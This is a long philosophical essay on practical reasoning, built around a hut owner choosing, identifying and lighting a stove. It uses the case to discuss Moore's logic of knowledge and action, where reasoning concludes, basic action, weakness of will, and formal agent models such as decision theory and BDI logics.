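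The defender can require a belief about *this* crate, formed or sustained by perceiving it now. That would handle the delay, but it concedes most of what Ford wanted. Small thinks the premise must itself include perception, and so can't be a mere belief. The crate example supports Ford's view of what the premise must be about, but it doesn't settle whether Small is right, because a belief that depends on perception would guide the owner to the same crate.

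Perception also has limits. A blog post, *S does not visually perceive pick-up-ability in the normal box* (2011), imagines two ring boxes that are identical on the outside, one ordinary and one that will explode if anyone touches it. Nobody can see that the rigged box can be picked up, because it can't be. Since the boxes look the same, the post argues that nobody can see that the ordinary box can be picked up either.

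One could object that people can sometimes see that something is so even if a clever fake would have fooled them. But the example does show that someone can see an object perfectly well, as the owner sees both crates, without seeing whether it offers a means. Ford can accept this, since he calls mere sense-perception only the "raw material" of practical recognition, in a passage that Small quotes. To recognise a crate as the one to buy, the owner has to combine what she sees with what she knows about stoves.

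### Means at a distance

People often act on things they can't perceive. If the owner orders the stove by telephone, she may not see it until it arrives. Small gives the similar example of thanking someone by email, where the writer acts on a recipient who is out of sight by acting on a keyboard within reach. The owner likewise has to find her telephone and dial a number. Someone in the warehouse then has to find the right crate, but the owner's reasoning was complete even if that person picks the wrong one.

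Ford's argument applies most clearly to actions on things, and is harder to apply to actions that involve no external object. Someone working out in her head how much coal she needs doesn't have to find anything before she can start. Even when an agent does have to recognise something, it need not be an object. An actor, for example, has to recognise when to deliver a line.

People also settle on means long before any particular one is in view. Someone flying from London to Chicago can plan to take a taxi home from the airport without a particular taxi in mind. Small thinks this is reasonable, like ordering insulation before choosing a heater, if the traveller expects that there will be taxis, that she will recognise one, and that she will know how to take it. Similarly, on 1 November the owner could reasonably expect a shop selling stoves to label them, so she made no mistake then in not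 planning for two identical crates. But by the 17th she needs more than that expectation.

### The safe and its combination

Researchers in artificial intelligence ran into the same gap when they tried to write planning programs for agents with incomplete knowledge. Suppose the owner keeps her £700 in a safe and has forgotten the combination. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, observes that planning systems of the time would typically conclude that she can open it, because she is physically able to dial any combination and one of them would work.

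In Moore's view, an agent who can't dial a combination because he doesn't know it has the same problem as one who tries to telephone someone without knowing the number, or to move "my favourite block" without knowing which block that is. None of them knows what action to take. The obvious remedy is to add "knows the combination" to the preconditions of dialling, but Moore thinks this is too specific because it doesn't capture what the cases have in common.

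He credits John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes with noticing the problem in 1969 but finds their solution too permissive. They asked whether dialling the combination was feasible for the agent and whether it would open the safe. Suppose the combination is 11-22-33. Dialling 11-22-33 is feasible for anyone who can work a dial, and it would open the safe, so anyone who can work a dial would count as able to open it.

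We can state the difference between knowing that some action will work and knowing of some action that it will work in two formulas:

1. Know(A, ∃x Works(x))
2. ∃x Know(A, Works(x))

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x such that". Formula 1 means that A knows that some action will work. Formula 2 means that there is a particular action that A knows will work. The owner satisfies formula 1 as soon as she knows that the safe has a combination, but she satisfies formula 2 only when she knows what the combination is. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, 1985) illustrates the contrast with an example adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Ralph, like most of us, knows that there are spies, but there is nobody he knows to be a spy.

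Moore interprets these formulas with possible worlds, which are ways that things might be for all the agent knows. Before the owner opens a crate, there are two:

| | Left-hand crate | Right-hand crate |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 kW stove | 3 kW stove |
| World 2 | 3 kW stove | 5 kW stove |

Formula 1 is true because each world contains a purchase that works, but formula 2 is false because no single purchase works in both. If she opens a crate, she rules out one of the worlds, and a single purchase then works in every world that is left. Formula 2 implies formula 1, since a purchase that works in all the worlds works in each of them, but the example shows that formula 1 does not imply formula 2.

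Moore uses this idea to define what an agent can do. In simplified notation, his condition for a single action is:

Can(A, Act, P) if ∃x Know(A, x = Act and Res(Do(A, Act), P))

Here Act is a description of an action, such as "dial the combination", and Res(Do(A, Act), P) means that P will result if A does Act. A can bring about P by doing Act if A knows which action the description refers to and knows that doing it will bring about P. Someone who has forgotten the combination still knows that dialing it will open the lock, but doesn't know which numbers to dial.

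For a plan with two steps, Moore requires less:

Can(A, (Act₁; Act₂), P) if Can(A, Act₁, Can(A, Act₂, P))

The agent must know now how to take the first step, and must know that she will then be able to take the second. If the owner has the combination on a piece of paper, she can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling, even though she doesn't yet know the number. Similarly, she can get the stove by opening a crate and then buying whichever crate contains it. The traveller's plan to take a taxi also meets this condition, as long as she knows she will be able to recognise one when she lands.

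Knowing which action to take requires the right kind of description. Moore notes that John might know that Bill has the same telephone number as Mary without knowing what Bill's number is. Similarly, if the assistant told the owner that the 5 kW stove was the one that arrived first, she would have a second true description of the stove but would still be unable to pick it out.

Anyone who understands a telephone number knows which number it is. Moore calls such an expression a standard identifier and treats it as referring to the same thing in every possible world. But most objects have no such name. In Moore's example, a man who picks up an unusual rock and puts it in his pocket surely knows what is in his pocket, although no word in the language names that rock. Moore leaves it to epistemology to say how else someone can know which thing something is.

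Ford's account helps here because the owner can identify a crate by seeing it and thinking of it as "this". Moore addresses part of the problem differently. Knowing which blocks to stack isn't enough if the agent doesn't know where they are, so he breaks the action down into moving a hand to one location and then to another, both of which the agent must know. A set of coordinates may be enough for a robot in a small world of blocks, but the owner is more likely to find the crate by sight.

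### Ability, opportunity and knowledge

For a means to be available to someone, she needs the ability to take it, the opportunity to take it and the knowledge of which action to perform. They call for different remedies:

| What the owner lacks | Example | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | She can't lift the crate | Get someone to help her |
| Opportunity | The shop has closed | Come back later or try another shop |
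| Knowledge | She can't tell the crates apart | Open one |

Kenny has an example that separates knowledge from the other two. Someone with a shuffled pack of cards, face down, can easily draw a card that is red or black, but she can't draw a red one on request, or a black one. Kenny concludes that being able to do one thing or another doesn't imply being able to do either of them. She has working hands, and 26 of the 52 cards are red. If she turns the pack face up, she can draw a red card immediately, so she lacked only knowledge.

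The owner is in the same position with the crates. She can buy a crate containing one stove or the other, but she can't yet buy the 5 kW one on request. She may get it by guessing, just as the card player will draw a red card about half the time, but that won't show that she was able to choose it.

Small adds a related contrast between believing and doing. The owner can believe that the stove is in the left-hand or the right-hand crate without forming a view about which, but she can't take one or the other without taking a particular one. So if she concludes only that taking one or the other would work, she has a sound belief but hasn't finished reasoning about what to do.

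Whether something is an opportunity can also depend on a person's abilities. Small gives the example of a ten-knot wind, which is an opportunity for an advanced sailor but an obstacle for a novice, even if both feel the same wind and know its speed.

Small goes further: "I can do this by doing that" is true only if the person believes it. On his view, it isn't yet true that the owner *can* get the 5 kW stove by buying the left-hand crate, though she could if she knew. Moore's definition has the same consequence, since it requires knowledge. But in everyday speech, someone who saw the crates being packed might truthfully tell the assistant, "She can get the stove by taking the one on the left." Both uses of "can" are legitimate, but only Small's helps to explain what the owner does, because she won't choose the left-hand crate for a reason she doesn't have.

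Moore describes an expert on piano technique who has never practised and can't play. He doubts that this person lacks any knowledge in the relevant sense, so he counts skill as a physical precondition. Small instead treats skill as part of practical reasoning. On both views, a sonata isn't available to this expert, even if they know exactly which keys to press.

### Conditions that nobody can list

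Suppose the owner opens the left-hand crate and finds the 5 kW stove. It will warm the hut only if the casting isn't cracked, the flue is clear, the floor can bear the weight, the coal merchant has coal and the van reaches the hut without an accident. Each of these conditions depends on others. For example, the flue is clear only if no bird has nested in it since the sweep came. She would think of some conditions only after something had gone wrong.

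This is the qualification problem, which Moore credits to a 1977 paper by McCarthy. It concerns what has to be true for an action to work, unlike the frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. It affects any planner that lists an action's preconditions, because any list that someone can write down will leave out some way for the action to fail.

Moore's example shows how researchers usually deal with it. In his formal description, someone can dial a number on a safe if the number could be a combination, the object is a safe and the person is in the same place as the safe. He also assumes that anyone in the same place as an object knows that they are. He admits that this isn't really true, since the safe might be hidden, but defends it because people asked what it takes to open a safe probably wouldn't think of that. He says that no one seems to have a good solution to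 the general problem.

His definition of "can" makes the problem worse, because it requires the agent to *know* that the action will bring about the result. If the owner had to rule out every crack, bird and accident before she knew this, the definition would imply that she can never heat the hut. So either a person can know that an action will work without ruling out every possible failure, or the definition describes an ideal that people only approximate.

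One response is to treat the conclusion as defeasible, like that of the man who took the tripe. Moore describes attempts to build formal logics for such reasoning, which he calls nonmonotonic. The owner can assume that conditions are normal unless she has evidence otherwise, conclude that the stove will work, and change her mind if she sees a crack.

This lets her act without checking an endless list of conditions, but she still has to decide how carefully to look for cracks. If she has heard that several stoves from the same foundry split when first lit, it would be careless to assume that hers is sound. If she hasn't, a quick look at the casting is probably enough. She can reasonably check the conditions that are most likely to fail, would do the most harm if they did, and are easy to check, and take the rest for granted.

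### Whether to search, test or turn back

If the right object is somewhere else, as when the watch is in a drawer, the agent has to search. If the candidates are in front of her but look alike, she needs a test. Moore describes a test as an action whose observable result depends on something the agent can't observe. For example, litmus paper dipped in a solution shows by its colour whether the solution is acidic. To learn this, the agent has to know that someone carried out the test, what colour the paper turned, and how the colour depends on the acidity. Someone who walks in and sees red paper on the table learns only that it is red.

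The owner may have an easier test than opening a crate. If she knows that the 5 kW stove is much heavier, she can lift a corner of each crate. Without that knowledge, she could find out which crate is heavier but not which one to buy.

Whether a test is worth its cost depends on what else she could do. Earlier, a habitable hut was worth £2,000 to her, which gave the stove an expected value of £1,350 and insulation with a heater one of £1,040. Suppose that the shop charges £450 for either crate, and that a hut at 12 °C is no use to her. Her options on the 17th are then as follows:

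| What she does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Opens a crate and buys the right one | £1,350, less the cost of opening it |
| Guesses, and can return a wrong crate by the 20th for a refund | £1,195 |
| Leaves the crates and buys insulation and a heater | £1,040 |
| Guesses, and has to keep whichever crate she takes | £450 |

If she can return the crate, a wrong guess still leaves her time to switch to insulation, so the value is 0.5 × £1,350 + 0.5 × £1,040 = £1,195. If she can't, a wrong guess costs her £450 and leaves too little for insulation, so the value is 0.5 × £1,350 − 0.5 × £450 = £450.

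So if the shop gives no refunds, she should be willing to pay up to £310 to open a crate. If opening one would cost more than that, or the shop won't allow it, she should buy insulation rather than guess, even though the stove was the better means when she could identify it. If the shop does give refunds, opening a crate is worth only £155 to her, and guessing is better than buying insulation. Cutting the wrong wire on a bomb can't be undone, so anyone who can leave safely should usually do that rather than cut a wire at random.

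Some searches are certain to succeed but take too long. If the combination of the owner's safe is three numbers from 0 to 99, there are 1,000,000 possibilities. Moore's rules for repeated actions seem to imply that she *can* open the safe by trying them all in order, since she always knows which combination to try next. At ten seconds each, working day and night, she might need 116 days. To have a stove by 1 December, she should look for the piece of paper, call a locksmith or borrow the £450.

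## From the last premise to the action

By the evening of 1 December the hut owner has a working stove, a basket of kindling and a box of matches. A cold hut takes a few hours to warm up, so she must light the stove at about six if the hut is to hold 16 °C overnight. She has chosen her means, but philosophers disagree about whether her reasoning concludes with lighting the stove, intending to light it, or believing that she ought to.

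### Three answers

On the usual reading of Aristotle's remark about the cloak, the reasoning ends in the action itself. Anscombe's layout also ends with an action, such as going to Hereford. Jonathan Dancy and Patricio Fernandez have defended this view more recently. Price quotes Fernandez's version: "The reasoning has not reached its completion until the action has."

Broome thinks the reasoning ends one step earlier, in an intention. In *The conclusion of practical reasoning*, Paul (2013) also argues that it ends in an attitude such as an intention, whose content is a type of action. On this view, the owner's reasoning ends in, for example, an intention to light the stove, which she could do in many ways, and not in the particular lighting that happens at two minutes past six. Raz thinks the reasoning ends a step earlier still, in a belief about what she has conclusive, or at least sufficient,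 reason to do.

The dispute is about where reasoning properly ends. Brunero points out in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* that reasoning can also stop without reaching a conclusion, as it would have if someone had shouted "Fire!" while the owner was still comparing stoves.

### The paralysed arm

Brunero tests the three answers on someone who is reading as the light fades. She intends to turn on the light, knows that she must flip the switch to do so, and intends to flip it. Then, without warning, paralysis stops her arm from moving.

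| If reasoning ends in | Then the reader |
|---|---|
| An action | Has not finished her reasoning |
| An intention | Finished when she formed the intention to flip the switch |
| A belief | Finished when she concluded that she had conclusive reason to flip it |

The first row seems wrong, because she made no mistake and has nothing left to work out, and her problem is with her arm. Broome concludes that "intending to act is as close to acting as reasoning alone can get us".

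In *The Conclusion of Practical Reason*, Tenenbaum (2007) defends the action view but discusses two more apparent counterexamples. In the first, a man who wants to read tries to turn on the light and hits the alarm switch by mistake. If his action were his conclusion, he would have inferred from his wish to read that he should set off the alarm, which would make him stupid rather than just clumsy. In the second, Larry decides at 11:45 to phone a restaurant at noon, but dies at 11:55. He never makes the call, even though he had finished working out what to do.

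Brunero uses Bratman's account of planning to explain these reactions. One of the main functions of an intention is to let completed reasoning affect what someone does later. If the owner decides at breakfast to light the stove at six, she can spend the day writing. An interruption at six would come between her completed reasoning and her action.

Raz replies that this kind of argument also defeats the intention view. A weak-willed person may reason perfectly to the belief that she should do something and still not form the intention to do it. Asking her when she will finish her reasoning would be odd, since she lacks only resolve. Brunero accepts this for the step from "I ought to" to "I intend to", but points out that people also reach intentions in other ways. Suppose the owner intends to warm the hut and believes that she will do so only if she lights the stove, but a noise distracts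 her before she forms the intention to light it. Here she does seem to have left her reasoning unfinished.

Raz also argues that reasoning involves discovering something, and that someone who already believes she has conclusive reason to act has nothing left to discover. Brunero answers that this argument would rule out ordinary inference too. A person can believe P, believe that P implies Q, and see that these support Q, without yet believing Q. When she then comes to believe Q, she discovers nothing new, but she is still reasoning.

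Alvarez's objection to the belief view is that a conclusion about what one ought to do isn't practical, because one can reach it without deciding to do anything. Brunero replies that such a belief can sometimes guide action as directly as an intention does. A cook who believes she ought to buy either garlic or ginger can decide to buy ginger without first forming an intention to buy one or the other. He concludes that practical reasoning can end in either a belief or an intention.

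### Replies on behalf of the action view

A defender of the action view could say that the reader at least *tried* to flip the switch, and that trying was her conclusion. Tenenbaum thinks something like this is right, but he sees a difficulty. If trying involves moving one's body, bad luck can prevent trying too. If trying is purely mental, it is hard to distinguish from an intention.

Dancy starts from successful cases, in which he thinks reasoning ends in action. He counts interrupted cases as reasoning too because they resemble the successful ones. Brunero objects that even a successful case may be a mixture of reasoning and an action based on it. He compares Dancy to a husband who promised to help when the football match ended, but who insists that the post-match programme is part of the match and that matches without one are imperfect.

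Dancy's positive case is more persuasive than this reply. In *Response to Schwenkler*, Dancy (2021) describes giving a student's paper a B+. He could first judge that it merits a B+, but he could also respond directly to its strengths and weaknesses by writing the grade. He writes it in pencil and with his right hand, though no reason favours either detail. So an action can be a response to reasons even if they don't settle everything about it.

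Tenenbaum has a different argument, which Luthra summarises in *Embodied Rational Agency* (2013). A man who rationally intends to turn on the light shoves his computer out of the way to get to the switch by the quickest route. His intention is sensible but his action is not, so the action itself seems open to assessment as reasoning. Luthra answers that the man had a second, foolish intention to shove the computer. This seems right, and it leaves the example giving little support to Tenenbaum's argument.

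The paralysis case shows that someone can reason faultlessly and not act, but it does not show by itself that her reasoning stops short of the action when she does act. Luthra supports that further claim with the idea that reasoning is figuring something out. Figuring out whether to go for a walk is different from going. This is convincing about deliberation, but less convincing if, as on Anscombe's order reading, practical reasoning is the way the parts of an action fit together, because the paralysed reader then has no action whose parts could fit together. The two sides may therefore disagree partly about what to call reasoning. The intention view gives the better answer when the question is whether someone *deliberated* badly.

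Eric Wiland argues in *In the Beginning Was the Doing* (2013) that if the conclusion of a practical syllogism is an action, one of the premises must be an action too. A scholar might reason from browsing the abstracts in a journal to reading one of the articles. Similarly, the owner is already warming her hut when she kneels at the stove, and she reasons from this to striking a match. This makes the last step less mysterious, since she doesn't have to get from a thought to a movement. But the account fits reasoning in the middle of a project better than reasoning at the start, as on 1 November, when the owner had an end but wasn't yet doing anything about it.

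### Why the search for means has to stop

The owner can heat the hut by lighting the stove, light the stove by lighting the kindling, and light the kindling by striking a match. Knowing that she can do one thing by doing another helps her only if she also knows how to do the second. Small (2018) argues in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge* that even infinitely many pieces of such knowledge would not be enough. The owner must also know how to perform at least one basic action, which is an action she can do without working out a means of doing it.

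Philosophers disagree about which actions are basic. Some allow only bodily movements, such as raising an arm. Others include things people learn to do, such as tying a shoelace or typing a word. The same act can be basic on one occasion and not on another. A person normally just raises her right arm, but if it is paralysed she might lift it with her left hand. She would then have to work out a means to something she never had to think about before.

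On a common view, deliberation stops at the level of basic action and skill takes over. The agent decides to type a word, and her fingers, in the words of a philosopher Small quotes, "just get on with the job by themselves". Michael Thompson and Douglas Lavin have attacked this view.

Thompson imagines pushing a stone along a path. To push it to the end, he must push it to the middle. If a curtain hid the second half, someone could ask why he was pushing the stone to the middle, and he could answer that he was pushing it to the end. So he seems to push it to the middle intentionally, as a means. But the first half also has a middle, and the same reasoning applies to each smaller half without limit. If every intentional action begins with a smaller one in this way, no action is basic.

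Kieran Setiya replies that the man doesn't care about the halfway point. The man foresees that the stone will pass through it, but only as a side effect of pushing it to the end. Small takes no position on this reply, though he doubts that it would help in every case. Someone who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 has to wait through 12:02, and can't avoid it as he might avoid a spot on the path.

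Lavin's objection is harder to avoid. An agent does not merely watch her own actions happen. Small contrasts this with someone who slams her hand on a table, knocks over the first of a friend's long line of dominoes, and watches in horror as the rest fall. She caused all of it, but only the slam was hers in the way that intentional actions are. If a typist's intention merely sets her fingers going, she seems to stand to her typing as this person stands to the falling dominoes. The same problem then applies to everything she does by means of basic actions, such as writing letters by typing.

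Small accepts both that there must be basic actions and that they can't be like this. He resolves the problem by arguing that basic actions contain means in a different form. Making a cheese and pickle sandwich involves buttering bread, cutting cheese and spreading pickle, each of which anyone can learn without knowing how to make the sandwich. Making a short parallel turn on skis involves extending the legs, leaning on the downhill pole and swinging the legs but not the hips. A skier can't fully understand any of these movements until she can make the turn. An expert knows the parts through knowing the whole, while a beginner moves stiffly because he puts the turn together from separate instructions.

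Small argues that the expert skier grasps the parts of a parallel turn because the skier can vary them on purpose. She can exaggerate the swing of her legs to show a friend how it goes, or press on the wrong ski to fall over and let him win a race. One could object that in these cases she has a special purpose and is deliberating about her technique, which she doesn't do when she just skis. Small replies that the expert's ordinary skiing has the same structure, because someone who gets round by other movements has not made a parallel turn.

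Luthra thinks capacities outside reason control many of the details of an action. A violinist often can't say how her fingers move, had to practise the movements, and is clumsy rather than irrational if she plays a wrong note. Luthra still counts these capacities as part of her agency, since others can admire her for using them well and she can owe the rest of the ensemble an apology for a blunder. If he is right, Lavin's typist isn't a spectator of her fingers, even if reason doesn't guide them.

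Each of them seems right about some details. One test is whether a person could change the detail for a reason. The owner can strike a match away from her body because her sleeve is loose, so her reasoning can guide that detail. The pressure of the match on the box matters just as much to whether it lights, but she probably couldn't say how hard she presses. Small could answer that she knows it as "the way one presses to strike a match", but that describes her skill without showing that reason guides the pressure from moment to moment.

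### Having the premises and not acting

In book VII, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers people who have the premises but do not act on them. He first describes the normal case, in a passage that Brunero quotes. Someone who accepts that everything sweet must be tasted, and that this thing is sweet, must taste it at once if he is "able and unhindered", a condition that excludes the case of the paralysed arm.

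Aristotle then distinguishes having knowledge from using it. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in a sense but can't use it, and he thinks strong appetite affects people similarly. In his example, a man accepts a general premise that forbids tasting something, but also believes that everything sweet is pleasant. He sees that this is sweet, and because he has an appetite for it, he acts on the second premise. He may still recite the first, but only as a drunk man recites the verses of Empedocles. He lacks, or can't use, the last premise, which is about the thing in front of him.

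Suppose the owner is drinking wine at her neighbour's house. She believes that she must leave at six to light the stove, and also that another glass would be pleasant. When the clock strikes six, she says "I really must go" but holds out her glass for more. On Aristotle's account, she hears the clock without properly taking in that it is *now* time to leave.

Some weak-willed people do seem to grasp the last premise. The owner might look at the clock, think clearly that she is making a mistake, and stay. Aristotle's account fits her less well, although later in the same book he mentions people who deliberate and then fail to stick to their conclusion because of what they feel. He also holds that a weak-willed person acts with appetite but not with choice, which can be true whether or not she is thinking clearly.

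At half past six the hut is dark and the stove is cold. That alone does not reveal why the owner hasn't lit it, but her behaviour usually does:

| Why she hasn't lit the stove | What an onlooker sees | What would get it lit |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | She stays by the neighbour's fire, agrees that she should go, and regrets it later | Removing the temptation, since reminding her does nothing |
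| Inability | She tries and fails, is surprised, and looks for another way | Help, or the return of her strength |
| Interruption | She has laid the kindling and is on the telephone | The end of the call, or a reminder |
| A changed mind | She puts the matches away and gives a reason | A better reason for lighting it |

These signs can mislead. A weak-willed person may make excuses that sound like a change of mind. If the owner decides over her second glass that 8 °C is warm enough after all, we can check whether she still thinks so in the morning. Weakness can also be hard to distinguish from inability. If she would get up at once for £100, she was probably able to get up without it, though an addict who cannot resist for long might also respond to a large enough sum. And an interruption can turn into weakness if the call ends at twenty past six and she goes on sitting by the telephone.

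### Lighting the stove

Suppose the owner leaves on time. This is her first stove, though she has struck matches all her life. By reasoning, she decided to heat the hut with a stove and concluded that 16 °C was warm enough and that she had to light it at six. She also reasons about some of her steps at the hearth, because she is following the maker's leaflet. She opens the damper so that the smoke will go up the flue, lays paper under the kindling, and adds the coal only when the wood has caught. These steps are like those of making the sandwich, since she could do any of them without knowing how to light a stove.

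She feels whether the kindling is dry without deliberating about it, much as Aristotle says that we tell by perception, not deliberation, whether a loaf is properly baked. She intends to light the paper, and her skill guides her grip, the angle of the match and the speed of the stroke without her working them out. She cups her other hand round the flame because there is a draught. She may not have thought about this first, but she could give the reason if someone asked.

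If the match snaps, she has been clumsy, and she takes another. If three in a row snap, she stops to examine them, finds they are damp, and looks for another means of lighting the paper.

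## Judging formal models of goal-directed agents

A formal model describes an agent in mathematics or logic, so that people can prove things about it or build a program that behaves as the model describes. The hut owner's month suggests five tests for such a model:

| Test | What the model should be able to represent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague ends | An end the agent has not yet made definite | She wants the hut "fit to live in" and has no temperature in mind |
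| Side effects | The difference between a means and a foreseen result that serves no end | She lights the stove for warmth, and the chimney smokes |
| Open means | A settled intention whose means are undecided | She is committed to a warm hut but not yet to a stove |
| Identification | A means the agent can describe but can't pick out | The 5 kW stove is in one of two identical crates |
| Revision | The grounds for giving up or changing an end or a plan | A neighbour offers her cheap insulation |

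A model that fails some of these can still be useful. Someone who only wants to predict what the owner will buy doesn't need to know whether she minds the smoke. But such a model leaves out part of what the owner does when she pursues an end.

### Expected utility and policies

The simplest decision-theoretic model lists every complete course of action, and the agent takes the one with the highest expected utility, as in the earlier comparison of the stove (£1,350) with insulation and a heater (£1,040).

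This model cannot represent a vague end, because it has to specify from the start how much better 16 °C is than 12 °C. It also cannot represent means that are still open, because the agent chooses an end and all the steps towards it together.

A utility function also doesn't separate side effects from goals. It assigns a single number to a warm hut with a smoking chimney. Suppose one owner wants the warmth and merely tolerates the smoke, while another wants to annoy his neighbour with the smoke and merely finds the warmth pleasant. Both may rank the stove above insulation, but only the first would prefer a smokeless stove at the same price. Their preferences therefore contain the distinction, but we have to add further courses of action to find it.

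The model handles identification well. The owner's choices at the shop are "take the left-hand crate" and "take the right-hand crate", each with an even chance of success. The modeller just has to avoid listing "take the 5 kW stove" as a third choice. Revision is also simple, because the agent recalculates when it learns something and ignores its earlier plan unless changing course has a drawback.

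Sequential decision models divide a course of action into steps. The standard version, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. A policy assigns an action to every state. The owner's policy might be to wait for the sweep, then order the stove if the flue is sound and insulation if it is cracked. If she can't observe the whole state, her policy can depend only on what she has observed. This restriction is also right for someone facing two closed crates, who can't see what is inside them.

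A policy leaves open what the owner will do only in the sense that she doesn't know on 1 November which heater she will buy. It already specifies which heater to buy for each state of the flue. An owner who has never thought about cracked flues has no such policy.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, also use actions that extend over time, called options. An option consists of the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. "Get a stove" could start whenever the owner has £450, include finding a supplier and taking delivery, and stop when the stove arrives or she learns that there are none. She can plan with "get a stove" as one step, and the stopping rule gives her grounds for giving up. But the option already contains a policy for getting the stove, so it resembles a recipe more than an intention to get one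 somehow.

Some reinforcement learners have no model of what their actions lead to and only learn which actions are rewarded. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still have intentions because they have a reward function, but concedes that someone else has to do the causal analysis that separates intended outcomes from side effects. This supports calling their behaviour intentional more than it supports claiming that they reason about means.

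### What a decision theorist can add

Defenders of decision theory can reply that these objections apply only to crude versions of it. They can add to the model actions that gather information, the time and effort that thinking takes, and uncertainty about what the agent wants.

Ordinary expected-utility calculations are enough to account for information-gathering. They gave both the value of waiting for the sweep and the value of opening a crate. The agent can also weigh the time and effort of more thinking against the likely gain, as the owner could when deciding whether to spend another day telephoning suppliers. An agent that does this will often leave details for later and keep to a plan without re-examining it.

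That explains much of what the 1988 architecture was for. But deciding how long to think also takes thought, and if the agent has to calculate the value of that too, it faces the same problem again. In practice, a designer has to give the agent a rule in advance for when to reopen a question. The agent then has a stored plan that it normally doesn't recalculate, which is very close to an intention. A decision theorist can welcome this result because it explains why an agent with limited time would have intentions, though it doesn't show that we can describe the agent without them.

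Uncertainty about preferences helps less. The owner could assign a 50% chance to 12 °C satisfying her, then spend a night at 12 °C to find out. This is a good model of an owner who doesn't know how cold she gets. It fits less well if she has yet to decide whether "fit to live in" means warm or furnished, because there may be no fact about her preferences for her to discover that night. She may still care a great deal about which reading she chooses, since she would look for different things under each, so the defender can't conclude that she must be indifferent.

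### Intentions that persist

Logics of intention start from the attitudes that decision theory tries to do without. In Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, an intention is a kind of persistent goal. Their model uses possible worlds, here complete histories that might turn out to be actual. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. From these it chooses some worlds, and its goals are whatever is true in all of the chosen ones. In outline, an agent has *p* as a persistent goal if:

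- it believes that *p* is not yet true;
- *p* becomes true later in all the worlds it has chosen;
- it will keep this goal until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible, or that the reason for wanting *p* no longer holds.

The definition allows an agent to have a goal before she has settled on the means, so the owner can have a warm hut as a persistent goal before she thinks of stoves. It also makes explicit when she can revise an intention. Suppose she intends to buy a particular stove because it is the cheapest way to heat the hut. If her neighbour then offers her insulation for £100, and the stove is no longer the cheapest way, she can drop the intention. But the definition doesn't determine which reasons an intention should depend on, or how much cheaper the alternative must be.

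Vague goals are harder for any logic of this kind to handle than generic ones. The owner's goal can be generic, such as "at least 12 °C", which is true in many different worlds. A vague goal such as "the hut is fit to live in" must also be either true or false in each world, so someone must already have decided what counts as fit to live in.

Foreseen consequences cause the best-known difficulty. If every world the owner considers possible has smoke whenever the stove is lit, every world she chooses has smoke too, and smoke becomes one of her goals. *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* calls this the "side effect or package deal problem" and illustrates it with someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt.

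Cohen and Levesque answer that smoke need not be a *persistent* goal. The owner was never committed to smoke, because if she came to believe that her stove was smokeless, she would stop choosing worlds with smoke, even though she had neither got any nor found it impossible.

But this is also true of many means. She intends to have the chimney swept only because she thinks the stove needs a clear flue. If she learned that it didn't, she would give up the sweeping as readily as the smoke. Saying that she intends the sweeping *relative to* her belief about flues doesn't distinguish it from the smoke, because she also has smoke as a goal relative to a belief.

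We can better tell them apart by what she does when something goes wrong. If the sweep doesn't come, she telephones another, but if the chimney doesn't smoke, she does nothing. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists this kind of tracking among the roles of intention it takes from Bratman. This tracking separates the two cases correctly, but it is only evidence of what she intends and doesn't explain why the smoke falls outside her plan.

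### Intentions as pruned futures

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention equal status with belief and desire, the other two attitudes in "BDI". They model each possible world as a tree of possible futures. Different trees represent what the agent doesn't know, and the branches within a tree represent what it can choose. The agent starts with the trees it believes possible, prunes them to the futures it wants, and then to those it commits to.

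Their paper *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, from the same year, applies this to Phil, a politician. He believes he can keep his seat in the House of Representatives, stand for the Senate, or retire. He isn't seriously considering retirement, so the branches where he retires appear in his belief trees but not in his goal trees. Keeping his House seat is worth 200 to him, winning a Senate seat 300, and losing the Senate race 100. He can also pay for an opinion poll before deciding. Rao and Georgeff show how to turn his decision tree into a set of possible worlds, one for each combination of chance events, so that an expected-utility calculation can select the branches he intends.

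The hut owner's intention trees can include a stove branch and an insulation branch, both leading to a warm hut. She has settled on the end but left the means open, and she can prune one branch later.

In its strict form, the model requires every intention tree to be a pruned goal tree and every goal tree to be a pruned belief tree. Suppose an agent intends a stove to burn and believes that it can't burn without smoke. Pruning can remove the branches on which the stove doesn't burn, but all the others contain smoke, so in the model she intends the smoke too. Rao and Georgeff call their conditions very strong and say that relaxing them solves some of the problems of possible-world models. If we allow an intention tree that matches nothing she believes possible, in which the stove burns without smoke, then smoke is no longer true in all her intention trees. But we could also allow one in which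 the stove burns without anyone having fitted it, and then she wouldn't intend to fit it. The relaxed model needs some other way to distinguish a side effect like smoke from a means like fitting the stove.

The crates raise a different problem. In one of the owner's trees the 5 kW stove is on the left, and in the other it is on the right. She could keep only the left-hand purchase in the first tree and only the right-hand purchase in the second. All her intended futures would then include buying the 5 kW stove, even though she doesn't know which crate to take. The pruning conditions allow this. Deriving her intentions from a decision tree should prevent it, because there she has to choose a crate before she learns what is in it. Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal has the same problem, and Moore's requirement that she know which action to take would fix both.

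Rao and Georgeff treat revision separately from pruning by describing commitment strategies. Their "single-minded" agent keeps an intention until it believes the intention is fulfilled or impossible to fulfil. An owner who followed this strategy would ignore the neighbour's insulation.

A later logic loses the advantage of letting an agent intend an end before choosing the means. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) defines intending a result as wanting it, thinking it possible but not yet true, and having adopted a plan from a library, where the agent believes the plan will achieve the result. On 1 November the owner has adopted no such plan, so by this definition she doesn't yet intend to warm the hut.

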